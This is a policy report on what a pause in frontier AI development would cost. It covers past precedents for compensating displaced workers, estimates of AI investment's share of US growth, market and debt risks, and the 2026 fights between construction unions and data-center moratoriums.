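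The programme mainly protected the jobs of scientists and engineers. Thousands of people lost their jobs at the Nevada test site, where drillers and construction workers had prepared the explosions. The government kept a smaller staff there and planned to stay ready to carry out a full test at two to three years' notice. When President Trump said in October 2025 that he had ordered new nuclear testing, officials had a site and a trained workforce.

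This kind of arrangement, like the B-1's test flights, suits people who want to pause a technology better than people who want to abolish it. It also gives an employer a reason to want the old work back. But a halt can last for decades even when the means of ending it remain in place, as it has at the nuclear laboratories.

### A list that Congress could not amend

Military bases were so hard to close that the Pentagon shut no major ones for about a decade after 1977, when Congress began requiring new studies and notice periods. Most members of Congress agreed the country had too many bases, but each wanted to protect the one at home.

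Suppose a list of military base closures affects 60 of the 435 districts in the House of Representatives. If members can remove bases from the list one at a time, the 60 who represent those districts can vote for each other's exemptions and trade favours with colleagues. If members can only accept or reject the whole list, the other 375 have little reason to help them.

Congress first used such a list in 1988 and set up a more detailed procedure in 1990. The defence secretary proposed closures using published criteria, and an independent commission held hearings, visited bases and could change the list. The president then had to accept or reject all of it. If the president accepted, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days. Members could still speak and vote against closing a local base, and tell their constituents they had fought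 it. Congress never stopped a list, and in 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting that year's closures.

The system depended on trust that politicians would not interfere, and this trust was easily damaged. In 1995 Clinton accepted a list that closed large air force repair depots in California and Texas, but tried to save jobs there by having private contractors do the work on the same sites. Many members of Congress accused him of protecting two states that mattered in the next election, and ten years passed before another round. That round cost about $35 billion instead of the expected $21 billion, and Congress refused the Pentagon's later requests for another.

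The base-closure commission could decide which bases to close because Congress already accepted that some should close. It could not have settled whether to build the B-1 bomber or allow fracking, because legislators disagreed about the goal itself. An all-or-nothing vote also does not itself help those who lose out. Towns that lost bases received planning grants and could take over surplus land, but through separate measures.

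### Which promises people believed

Many people who depend on a threatened industry would accept help in principle. In a survey of 248 Appalachian residents and 1,001 people across the United States, both groups supported pension funding, health care and compensation for lost income, according to the Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Fossil Fuel communities support climate policy coupled with just transition assistance*. But workers usually give up their jobs before they receive most of what the government has promised, and they may then have no way to enforce the promise.

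Gazmararian and Tingley, political scientists at Princeton and Harvard, give several reasons to doubt that promises of support for displaced workers will be kept. A new government may cancel its predecessor's programme, and taxpayers may tire of paying for it. Once a plant closes and its workers scatter, they lose the bargaining power that won them the promise. Workers may also doubt that the new jobs will last, pay well or go to local people. In several regions with large fossil fuel industries, respondents were more pessimistic than those nationwide about whether green investment would employ local workers.

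Many Americans doubt that the government will keep its economic promises. In their book chapter *Asking People, Communities, and Companies* (2023), Gazmararian and Tingley asked 3,018 Americans about a federal promise to invest in their area for ten years. Seventy-one percent were either unsure that the investment would continue or sure that the government would cut it. Only 11% of the public thought the federal government had always kept its economic promises to their area. One local official in Indiana said, "Promises mean nothing," and local officials as a group were even more doubtful than the public about future investment.

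Gazmararian and Tingley ran experiments on a national sample to learn which commitments people would believe. Each respondent read about hypothetical programmes whose terms varied at random.

| Commitment | Effect |
|---|---|
| Nobody can reverse the tax credits for new jobs | Support rose |
| Only lawmakers can reverse them, not a president or governor alone | Support was higher than when one leader could |
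| Both parties support the programme | Weak support from the two parties reduced approval more than any other feature |
| Workers need not repay training loans if too few jobs appear | More people said they would enrol or recommend the training |
| The loans make up a larger share of the state's budget | No clear effect on willingness to enrol |
| The area also gets guaranteed money for schools | No overall effect, but slightly more Republicans and independents chose the programme |

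The training loans worked because they gave the government a reason to keep its word. If it stopped supporting the new industry and the jobs did not appear, it would lose the money it had lent. A larger budget did not have the same effect, perhaps because an expensive programme is also tempting to cut.

In another experiment, respondents imagined a pollution rule that would cause layoffs at the main employer where they worked. They were more willing to support the rule when aid for workers had backing from both parties or when a future Congress could not reverse it. Overall, 69% supported the rule, but 60% expected the government to cut the aid.

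The layoffs were hypothetical, and most respondents did not work in a threatened industry, so people facing a real closure might be harder to persuade. Congress also can't make the most reassuring promise, because a later Congress can repeal almost any spending law. Support from both parties is possible but rare. No Republican senator voted for the 2022 climate law, and about half the public expected the Republican Party to try to reverse it. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the law's clean-energy tax credits early.

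A permanent law can also disappoint if its funding doesn't last. The U.S. Code's *Department of Energy defense nuclear facilities workforce restructuring plan* (2025) records that Congress re-enacted the 1992 provision for nuclear workers in December 2025. But the yearly budget of the office that carried it out fell from $200 million in 1994 to $61 million in 1998, partly because there were fewer layoffs. The provision's rehiring preference covers only people who were working at a weapons site by 27 September 1991, and the Department of Energy requires them to renew their claim every year.

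Workers can rely less on trust if they receive the money before or at closure. In Spain, the redundancy payments were safer in this respect than the local investment, which the government spread over eight years. A union can also ask the government to put the money in a separate fund before the halt begins, or to delay the halt until the replacement jobs exist. Governments have reason to resist both, since the first requires a large sum at once and the second could let workers delay the halt indefinitely. Miners and assembly workers seldom have as much bargaining power as the staff at Diablo Canyon had.

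## What an AI slowdown would cost the wider economy

Some opponents of slowing AI say a slowdown would push the American economy into recession. AI investment is large enough to make the claim plausible. A recession would make compensation much harder to provide, because the government would have to support far more people while collecting less tax.

### The reaction in September 2026

Amodei published his call to pace frontier AI development on Saturday, 12 September 2026. When the New York markets reopened on Monday, shares in companies that supply data centers fell, while shares in several companies that pay for data centers rose. The PHLX index of semiconductor companies fell 5.9%, and Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta each gained 2% or more, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Leaders Are Calling for a Slowdown*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost only 0.5%.

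Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that if AI progress slowed, the big cloud companies would "just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell, but Nvidia and other chipmakers would lose orders.

That Monday's share prices are a poor measure of what a real pause would do. Oil had jumped to $107 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year government bonds was close to 5%, and investors expected the US Federal Reserve to raise rates that week, according to Mint's *The tech selloff is about more than AI slowdown fears*, so some of the fall had nothing to do with Amodei. But Luria doubted that the companies were really slowing down, because none had announced a moratorium on training. If other investors shared that doubt, a pause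 they believed in could cause a much larger fall.

President Trump had called data centers the "Golden Goose" since at least 31 August, when he warned Americans that they would have only themselves to blame if they killed it (Basu, 2026, *Let data reign*). He repeated the warning on 14 September (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’*). He also wrote that AI and data centers would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders (The New Republic, *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*).

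Two days later, Dayen (2026), a critic of the industry, made a similar argument in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* He wrote that a country which stakes so much of its economy on one new technology cannot let it fail or even slow down, or everything else will stop too. Dayen was criticising this dependence on AI, which Trump had celebrated. Dayen also thought Anthropic and OpenAI would gain financially from slowing down, at the expense of their suppliers and Wall Street. Both men assumed AI was holding up the American economy, but economists disagree about how far that is true.

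### How much American growth comes from AI

Published estimates of AI's contribution to American growth range from zero to more than a percentage point a year. Most of the difference comes from how economists treat imports.

Gross domestic product, or GDP, measures what a country produces. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on an American data center, including $750 million on servers from Taiwan. Statisticians count the full $1 billion as investment, then subtract the $750 million as imports to remove the foreign production included in the investment figure. GDP rises by $250 million, and the imports themselves do not shrink the economy. Looking at the investment figure alone would overstate the effect on American output by a factor of four.

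The most quoted early estimate of AI investment's contribution to growth did not subtract imports. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. He warned that growth would not have been close to zero without that investment, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and the extra growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the difference, according to Fortune (2025). Goldman Sachs economists later subtracted the imports and concluded that AI investment had made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

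In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) show how much AI investment's contribution to economic growth can vary from one quarter to the next. They added up investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. The table uses the data published with their note, in percentage points of growth at an annual rate.

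| Quarter | AI-related investment | Net imports of computers | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 0.99 | −0.49 | 0.50 |
| April–June 2025 | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| July–September 2025 | 0.43 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| October–December 2025 | 0.75 | −0.61 | 0.14 |
| January–March 2026 | 1.18 | −0.45 | 0.73 |

The estimate also depends on which categories are counted. In early 2026, software provided 0.53 of the 1.18 points, but this covers all business software, much of which has little to do with AI. Without software, the contribution after imports would have been 0.20 points. Data center construction added 0.03 points. Soto and his co-authors describe their method as a rough approximation, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI.

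AI-related spending added an average of 0.58 percentage points to American GDP growth over the four quarters to March 2026, according to Federal Reserve data. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reported, citing Federal Reserve researchers, that such spending had accounted for roughly 20% of GDP over the preceding year. That can't be right, because a fifth of GDP would be more than $6 trillion, about as much as the industry plans to spend in total by 2030. CBS probably meant a fifth of GDP growth, which would match the Federal Reserve data if the economy had grown by a little under 3%.

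Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, later made a fuller estimate with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, companies' spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Furman estimated that the investment boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These are total effects since mid-2024, so they are not directly comparable with estimates of growth in a single year.

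If the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the same model implies growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year and a quarter of a point lower the year after. Furman called this "nothing resembling a recession". He also cautioned that it was only one model. In his simulation, people form expectations from past patterns in the data, so it may miss a sudden panic.

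Growth depends on the change in spending from one year to the next. If companies spent the same amount on AI next year as this year, AI investment would add nothing to growth, although no one building a data center would need to lose a job. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates that AI investment is adding about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2026, so a levelling off would lower growth by that much. The firm expects each further 10% cut in AI spending to lower growth by about 0.1 points. Furman's figures imply a similar effect. He puts all spending on data centers and their equipment at about 2.5% of GDP, so a 10% cut would be 0.25% of GDP. If three-quarters of that cut fell on imports, American output would fall by about 0.06%.

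### Share prices and household spending

The larger risk comes through the wealth effect, in which households spend more when their shares and other assets rise in value and less when they fall. Wealthier Americans own most shares, and many have spent more freely as the S&P 500 almost doubled over three years.

In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens estimated the effect of share prices falling by a quarter, from about 40 times company earnings at the time to 30 times. Households would lose $10 trillion. Research suggests that they cut spending by about two cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so spending would fall by $200 billion, or about 0.65% of GDP. Bivens thought the real number might be smaller, partly because prices could take more than a year to fall.

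Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS that rising share prices were adding about 0.5 percentage points to growth in 2026. He said a 20% fall in the S&P 500 would turn that boost into a 0.5-point drag, leaving growth a percentage point lower. Bivens's method gives a similar estimate of the drag. A 20% fall would cost households about $8 trillion and reduce their spending by $160 billion, just over 0.5% of GDP.

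Half of Brown's one-point loss comes from the crash, and the other half comes from the end of the present boost, which would disappear even if share prices only stopped rising. A slowdown that left share prices flat for a year would therefore reduce growth by about half a point through this channel.

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in early 2026, and economists expected 1.8% for the following quarter, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Losing one point would cut growth from about 2% to about 1%, which Brown called a sharp slowdown but not a recession. If AI investment also stopped growing, growth would fall by another 0.3 points. A 10% cut in that investment would take off a further 0.1 points, leaving growth at about 0.6%.

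By the same arithmetic, if every American company stopped buying data centers and everything that goes in them within a year, the domestic quarter of that spending, about 0.6% of GDP, would disappear. Together with the 20% fall in shares and the end of investment growth, this would reduce economic growth from 2% to about 0.1%. This rough calculation ignores layoffs at other businesses as customers cut back, as well as any help from lower interest rates. It also assumes a far more drastic stop than most proposals for a pause would require.

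### Three scenarios for a downturn

Fitch, a company that rates the safety of debt, modelled a much worse fall in the markets.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Effect on the US economy | Recession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | The building boom ends and AI share gains disappear | Growth 0.5 points lower, then 0.25 points lower | No |
| Capital Economics | The S&P 500 loses 20% | Growth about 1 point lower | No |
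| Fitch | US shares fall 35% in six months, other markets fall 15%, investors lose confidence | GDP falls 0.6% in 2027 | Yes |

The wealth effect explains only part of Fitch's recession. By Bivens's method, a 35% fall would cost households about $14 trillion and reduce their spending by about 0.9% of GDP. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2% in 2027, Fitch's scenario lowers growth by 2.6 points, nearly three times as much. Most of the damage must therefore come from other causes, such as nervous companies cancelling investments and foreign customers buying less. Canada and Mexico would each lose more than 2% of GDP, and world growth would fall below 1%, according to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*.

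Opponents of a pause can reasonably cite the Fitch scenario as evidence that a big enough crash in AI shares would cause a recession. It isn't evidence that a pause would cause such a crash, because Fitch assumed a 35% fall and worked out the consequences. On 14 September, the first trading day after the heads of the leading AI companies said they favoured a slower pace, the S&P 500 fell by 0.5%.

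None of these three scenarios models a planned pause. The losses from a pause could be smaller than those from a crash, because a government could announce it in advance and AI companies could keep selling the models they already have. They could also be larger, because companies would have to wait for permission to resume, whereas after an ordinary crash they can invest again as soon as they see a chance of profit. Uncertainty about when the pause would end could keep investors away for longer.

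### Debt

At first, the largest technology companies paid for data centers mostly from their profits. In the third quarter of 2025, their capital investment exceeded what they earned from operations for the first time, according to Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). They borrowed much of the difference. Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX together sold about $182 billion of bonds, according to The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says*, and another rating agency cut Oracle's debt to one step above junk.

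Borrowers would still have to repay their debts after a slowdown. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, asked who would pay for the leases, debt and power contracts if demand for computing grew more slowly than expected, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*. Microsoft and Alphabet could cover the payments from their other profitable businesses, but a company that does little except rent out AI chips might not be able to.

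CoreWeave is the best-known company of that kind. In the autumn of 2026 its shares fell more than 40% in a month, and investors demanded a yield of over 16% on some of its debt, which means they saw a real danger of default. The company then reported that its revenue had grown 168% in a year, and its shares jumped by nearly a quarter in one day, according to Invesco's *Why the AI story may be stronger than skeptics think*. CoreWeave could support its debts as long as demand for computing power kept growing, so a halt that weakened that demand would endanger it.

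A few such bankruptcies would not necessarily cause a recession. The worst financial crises usually involve banks, because a bank in trouble stops lending to everyone. Neil Shearing, chief economist of Capital Economics, pointed out that heavy borrowing by banks was more central to the housing crisis of the 2000s than it is to the AI boom. Fitch thought markets could absorb a modest pullback, though not necessarily a large and long one. The effect through credit is the hardest to estimate, because no one can be sure in advance which lenders would take losses.

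### Suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea

Imports keep AI's contribution to American GDP small, and those imports are other countries' exports. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% two years earlier, according to Axios. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's main type of computer memory.

Shearing estimated that a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth and expected Taiwan and South Korea to suffer more, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). American factories made more of the equipment during the dot-com boom of the 1990s than they do now. On 14 September, shares in SK Hynix fell 6.3% and those in ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, fell 6.7%, although Taiwan's largest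 chipmaker fell only 1.2%.

A pause could do little harm to American employment and still put many people out of work in Asia. Any assessment of the cost should include those job losses. They would also be a practical problem for advocates of an international agreement, who would need cooperation from the governments of chip-making countries. Those governments would have good reason to ask for compensation.

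### What lower interest rates could offset

When spending falls in one part of the economy, a central bank can cut interest rates and encourage spending elsewhere. How much this would help depends on whether the economy was short of workers or short of customers to begin with.

In 2026 the US economy was closer to having too few workers than too many. Furman notes that unemployment was already about as low as the Federal Reserve thinks sustainable, and inflation was above its target. In those conditions the AI boom pushed up interest rates and made other things more expensive to build. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs, spending fell by 22% on new factories and by 13% each on offices and warehouses. The AI boom did not cause all of this decline,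 but some of these projects would become affordable again if interest rates fell.

Furman guessed in 2025 that other growth might have replaced about half of AI's contribution, which gives a rough idea of how much of the loss from a slowdown could be offset. His 2026 results already include the Federal Reserve's likely response, so it would be wrong to halve them too. Brown's estimate of a one-point loss is a simpler calculation that appears to leave out interest rates, so the real loss might be smaller.

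Lower interest rates would help only slowly, because companies take a year or more to plan new projects after borrowing becomes cheaper. The help might also be limited if inflation stayed high for other reasons. Oil prices rose sharply in 2026, and after consumer prices rose 0.4% in October, investors were considering the possibility of further rate increases. Weaker AI spending would ease some of the pressure on prices, but the Federal Reserve might be unwilling to cut rates quickly while energy was still expensive.

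### The share falls of autumn 2026

AI shares fell heavily that autumn, although no government had paused anything. They dropped in early November, when the Democrats' midterm victory made investors worry about new limits on data centers, and recovered within about a week. According to Ferguson's *Jensen Huang and the Great Man Theory of AI*, the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, was later 18% below its high, and markets in Seoul and Shanghai had fallen much further. The brief departure of Nvidia's chief executive had added to the alarm.

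This was close to the fall that Capital Economics had modelled, but the loss to households was probably smaller because the Nasdaq depends more on technology than the S&P 500 does. Households also take time to change their spending, so the effect of the autumn's losses on the economy may not be clear until well into 2027.

Many investors doubted that AI would earn enough to pay for the data centers. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), a conversation between three economists, Jared Bernstein said the industry had a little under $300 billion in revenue and would need $2 trillion to $3 trillion to justify its planned spending. Capital Economics forecast that AI investment would grow more slowly in 2027 and shrink in 2028 even without a pause.

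People could easily blame a pause for a downturn that was already coming, as they later blamed the Senate vote on the supersonic transport for the slump in Seattle. If AI investment was going to shrink in 2028 anyway, a pause that began that year would cause only the additional loss. But a pause in the middle of a crash would do more harm to each person it put out of work, because displaced workers lose far more pay when unemployment is high. Advocates who expect the boom to end on its own therefore have some reason to want the pause either before the crash or well after it.

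### How the cost depends on what stops

No published estimate covers the different kinds of halt, so the comparison below is an inference from the evidence above. The direct losses are upper limits based on Furman's spending and import figures. They exclude the effects of lower share prices and unpaid debts.

| Kind of halt | Spending at risk | Direct loss of US output | Likely to lose most |
|---|---|---|---|
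| Pause on training stronger models | Part of new orders for chips and data centers | A fraction of 0.6% of GDP | Chipmakers, indebted data-center companies |
| Cap on total computing power | Nearly all new capacity, except replacements | Up to 0.6% | Suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea, AI customers |
| Stop on data-center construction | Buildings first, then the equipment for them | About 0.2% at first, up to 0.6% later | Builders, then chipmakers |

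AI companies could still sell their existing models during a pause on training. Furman told Krugman that as models improve, people can use older ones for most purposes, which suggests that many customers would keep paying. Companies could also use some of the chips intended for training to serve customers. CoreWeave's managers said that customers wanted about ten times the capacity it had left for 2027, so there may be plenty of demand for those chips. Chips also wear out after five or six years, and companies would keep replacing them. Public data do not show what share of new data centers is for training, so it is uncertain how large a loss of orders a pause would cause.

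Share prices could fall further than those orders would suggest. Furman also argued that even a small chance of one company dominating the world economy could justify a very high valuation. A temporary pause would only postpone that chance, but a permanent ban on superintelligence would largely remove it. Investors might then value AI companies much lower even if their current sales held up. The permanent ban is therefore the proposal most likely to cause a large fall in share prices without stopping much economic activity.

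The economic effect of a cap on computing power would depend on what it limited. The draft international agreement would limit the size of each training run, so its economic effect would resemble that of a training pause, although the limit is low enough to affect many more companies. A cap on the total number of chips in use would cost the economy considerably more. Once the existing chips were fully used, businesses that wanted more AI could not get it at any price, and computing would become more expensive for everyone else. The owners of existing data centers would profit from the shortage.

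A halt to data-center construction would at first cut only a small part of data-center spending. In May 2026, companies were spending $59 billion a year on data-center buildings, about 0.2% of GDP. About 90% of this money stays in the United States, compared with only about 10% of spending on computers, so each dollar cut from construction harms American workers much more than a dollar cut from computers. Local jobs and tax revenue would fall first. Projects already under way would probably continue, as Brown expects, so the losses would build up over several years. A long halt would eventually end most equipment orders too, because new servers need buildings to house them.

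## Data-center moratoriums and the unions

In 2026 states and towns across the United States began to halt data-center construction, and construction unions fought back by warning of lost jobs. This was the first large test of the job-loss objection to halting AI infrastructure, but few of the moratoriums had much to do with the risks of AI. Most opponents of data centers worried about electricity bills, water, land and pollution. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) adds that some feared AI would take jobs or give technology companies too much power. A town that pauses construction because of its power bills may well allow it again once developers agree to pay for their own electricity.

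By late July at least 15 states had considered a pause, and at least 100 localities had approved one.

### A federal bill aimed at AI

The main exception is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026, six months before Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office called the moratorium a "reasonable pause" to AI development for the safety of humanity. The act's findings quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out.

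The moratorium would cover any data center that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover others that draw more than 20 megawatts, about as much as 16,000 homes, if they have the densely powered or liquid-cooled servers typical of AI. Work could resume only after Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. The laws would have to require federal officials to approve AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, keep new data centers from raising consumers' bills or harming the environment, and let nearby communities refuse them. Congress might take years to agree on all this, so a construction worker would have little reason to treat the halt as temporary.

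State and local moratoriums mostly withhold new permits. Under the Sanders bill, construction could not "commence or proceed", so crews would also have to leave sites where they were already working. In *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026), the electricians' union IBEW counted more than 1,600 American data centers under construction. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to move the work abroad. Data centers built after the moratorium would have to provide union jobs, but the bill offers construction workers no pay during the moratorium.

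Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine Democratic co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, also called for a national moratorium. The pipefitters' union (UA) complained in *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) that his call had "blindsided allies and opponents alike". The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress of 2026, but Pallone is in line to lead the committee when Democrats take control of the House in January 2027.

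### Construction work, permanent posts and taxes

Data centers accounted for 2.3% of American construction spending in the spring of 2026, according to census figures in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026) put the share at nearly 30%. That can't be right, because it would be more than $600 billion a year, about ten times what companies were spending on data-center buildings.

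Some union branches depend on data-center work far more than the industry as a whole does. In *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026), officials said that data centers supplied at least 40% of the hours worked by building-trades members around Columbus, Ohio. For Local 26 of the electricians' union, in the Washington area, the share was at least half. Electricians have the most at stake because, by their union's account, electrical contractors receive 45 to 70% of the cost of building a typical data center. In southwestern Pennsylvania, where power stations had been closing, a boilermakers' branch went four years without recruiting an apprentice. It then assembled a class of more than 200, because data centers need so much electricity that companies are building power plants again.

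The pipefitters' union estimates that it has members on more than 90% of the country's data-center projects, but a contractors' association thought that only about a third of the workforce was unionised, as in other commercial construction.

Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. Virginia's legislative auditors reported in 2024 that construction of a typical large site employs about 1,500 people at its busiest point. Construction usually takes 12 to 18 months. The finished data center employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contractors. If a site averaged 1,000 workers over 18 months, construction would provide 1,500 job-years, as many as the permanent staff would provide in 30 years.

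The auditors attributed 74,000 jobs in Virginia to the data-center industry, a modelled estimate that includes jobs at suppliers and local shops. Most of the benefit came from construction, so many of these jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new projects. A long moratorium would end them even if every existing data center stayed open.

Local governments get a longer-lasting benefit. Data centers supplied about 31% of local revenue in Loudoun County, which has been able to lower its tax rate on homes. This revenue is attractive because data centers need few public services and add no students to local schools. The share was much smaller elsewhere in Virginia, and less than 1% in one locality. The state also gave up $928 million in one year through a sales-tax exemption for the industry, so Virginians as a whole gained less than Loudoun's figures suggest.

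A pause on new permits would at first leave Loudoun's data-center revenue in place. But much of that revenue comes from a yearly tax on computer equipment, which loses taxable value quickly unless owners replace it. The Sanders bill would forbid upgrades to existing data centers as well as new construction. If the ban on upgrades covered replacing old servers, Loudoun could lose a good part of this revenue within a few years.

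### "A string of temporary jobs"

Opponents of data centers often dismiss the construction work as temporary. Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, replied that construction "is about a string of temporary jobs", according to Plautz. An electrician may wire a school one year and a hospital the next, and people don't object to either project because the electrician's work on it ends.

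Shedlock's reply is a good answer for the workers. It is less convincing for a county considering a tax break, because the county may give up many years of revenue for work that ends within two years and is partly done by people who live elsewhere.

The reply also implies that the harm from a moratorium depends on what else the workers could build. EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* reports that worker shortages were the leading cause of construction delays in 2026 and that other builders were competing for the same electricians. Some electricians would therefore find other work quickly.

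Workers laid off by a halt to data-center construction might not all find other building jobs. *A data center moratorium would undermine America's future*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that puts the contractors' case, says annual data-center spending had grown by $16 billion since the start of 2024, while all other private non-residential construction had shrunk by $55 billion. The article presents data centers as offsetting the decline, though their growth made up for less than a third of it. Lower interest rates after a halt might revive some of the other construction, but probably too slowly for workers who had just been laid off.

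In *Opposition to Proposed Data Center Moratorium Legislation*, IBEW Local 43, which represents electricians in central New York, answered the complaint about permanent jobs differently. It argued that the substations, power lines and storage that data centers need would provide years of construction work and long-term utility jobs, outlasting any single building site. Households may end up paying for part of this work through their electricity bills, which many opponents object to. The union wants data centers to cover those costs.

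Stephen Lerner, a veteran organiser, thinks the data-center boom could weaken the construction unions. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he recalls that when union members in Washington moved to well-paid work on the city's Metro in the 1970s and 1980s, non-union firms took over more of the ordinary building work. Unions could lose more of that work during the current boom and struggle to win it back afterwards. The Metro alone can't explain why the unionised share of American construction workers fell from 80% after the Second World War to 11%, but a union branch that gets half its hours from one industry has reason to worry.

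### How labour divided

Unions whose members build data centers mostly opposed a halt, and support for one came mainly from other unions. In May, the electricians' union (IBEW) sent a memo asking its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban and for strong labor standards. North America's Building Trades Unions, the umbrella body for construction unions, announced an agreement with OpenAI on labor standards and apprenticeships in March and expanded a training partnership with Microsoft in April.

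The companies get political help in return. Union members attend council meetings and speak for projects that few other residents will defend. In September, AI companies and unions formed a joint group to work with governments on data-center standards (Nichols 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*).

Mark McManus, the pipefitters' president, told Levy that if the union refused to build data centers, "the data centers would still be getting built". That is a fair argument against a boycott by one union, because non-union firms would take the work. It does not apply to a legal moratorium, which would stop those firms too.

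National Nurses United endorsed the Sanders moratorium. Its leaders say hospitals are using AI to justify unsafe staffing and to overrule nurses' judgement. About half a dozen union leaders stood with Sanders at an event in April, but only those representing nurses and flight attendants explicitly supported a slowdown, and the flight attendants' union had not endorsed the bill. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said the teachers wanted safeguards, not a moratorium, and were deferring to the AFL-CIO.

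The AFL-CIO has to satisfy both construction workers and nurses. At its June convention, delegates passed a resolution demanding that union members build the data centers, that technology companies pay their share of energy and water costs, and that employers face new rules on using AI. In Semafor's *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, the interviewer suggested that the federation would not support a moratorium, and its president, Liz Shuler, agreed. She said the convention had decided not to set workers against communities. The construction unions got what they most wanted, because building would continue while the other unions waited for rules on AI. Sara Nelson, the flight attendants' president, thought the resolution did not go far enough.

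Some affiliates went further than the AFL-CIO. In August AFSCME's *Data Centers* (2026) told branches of the public employees' union to consider supporting state and local moratoriums. The union's members depend on public budgets, and the resolution says that tax breaks for data centers cost governments more than they bring in. In Michigan, the AFL-CIO's regional body for four counties demanded a pause on new large data centers. Its president, Ian Robinson, said most of its members got no benefit from the construction but "sure as hell pay the cost", according to WEMU's *Huron Valley Area Labor Federation calls for data center moratorium*. Other labor bodies stayed closer to the national position. The Washington State Labor Council's *Resolution In Support Of High-Road Standards for Data Center Development* (2026) asked for wage, energy and water standards but not a pause.

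### What happened in the states

The main state proposals varied a good deal in length. The table draws on Brookings, KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) and Sundberg's *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium* (2026).

| State | What would stop | For how long | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Permits for data centers | Until November 2027 | Vetoed |
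| New York | State environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Up to one year | In force since July |
| New Mexico | New large data centers | Possibly 18 months | Legislators drafting a bill; governor-elect promises an earlier pause |
| Washington | All new data-center construction | Three years | Campaigners' demand; governor prefers regulation |

Maine's unions supported a bill to study possible restrictions until legislators added a temporary ban. The unions then withdrew their support, according to Plautz, but the legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because it did not exempt one project with strong local support. The unions got the result they wanted, but it is unclear how much they contributed to it, since they had failed to stop the bill in the legislature and a single exemption would have met the governor's stated objection.

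Colorado's unions had more obvious influence, although the bill there would have imposed clean-energy requirements and other restrictions on data centers rather than a moratorium. Its sponsor, Senator Cathy Kipp, added tax incentives to win labor over, but a coalition that included the state AFL-CIO still opposed it. The coalition said the rules would make Colorado the hardest state to build in and could push projects into Wyoming. Kipp withdrew the bill in May, days before the session ended, and said it could never have passed without labor's support.

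Kipp's incentives probably failed because they helped only some projects, while the restrictions could have driven other projects away. A union concerned with total hours of work would want to know which effect was larger. Kipp's account is the strongest evidence that union opposition defeated a data-center bill in 2026. Plautz reports that union opposition helped defeat other bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania.

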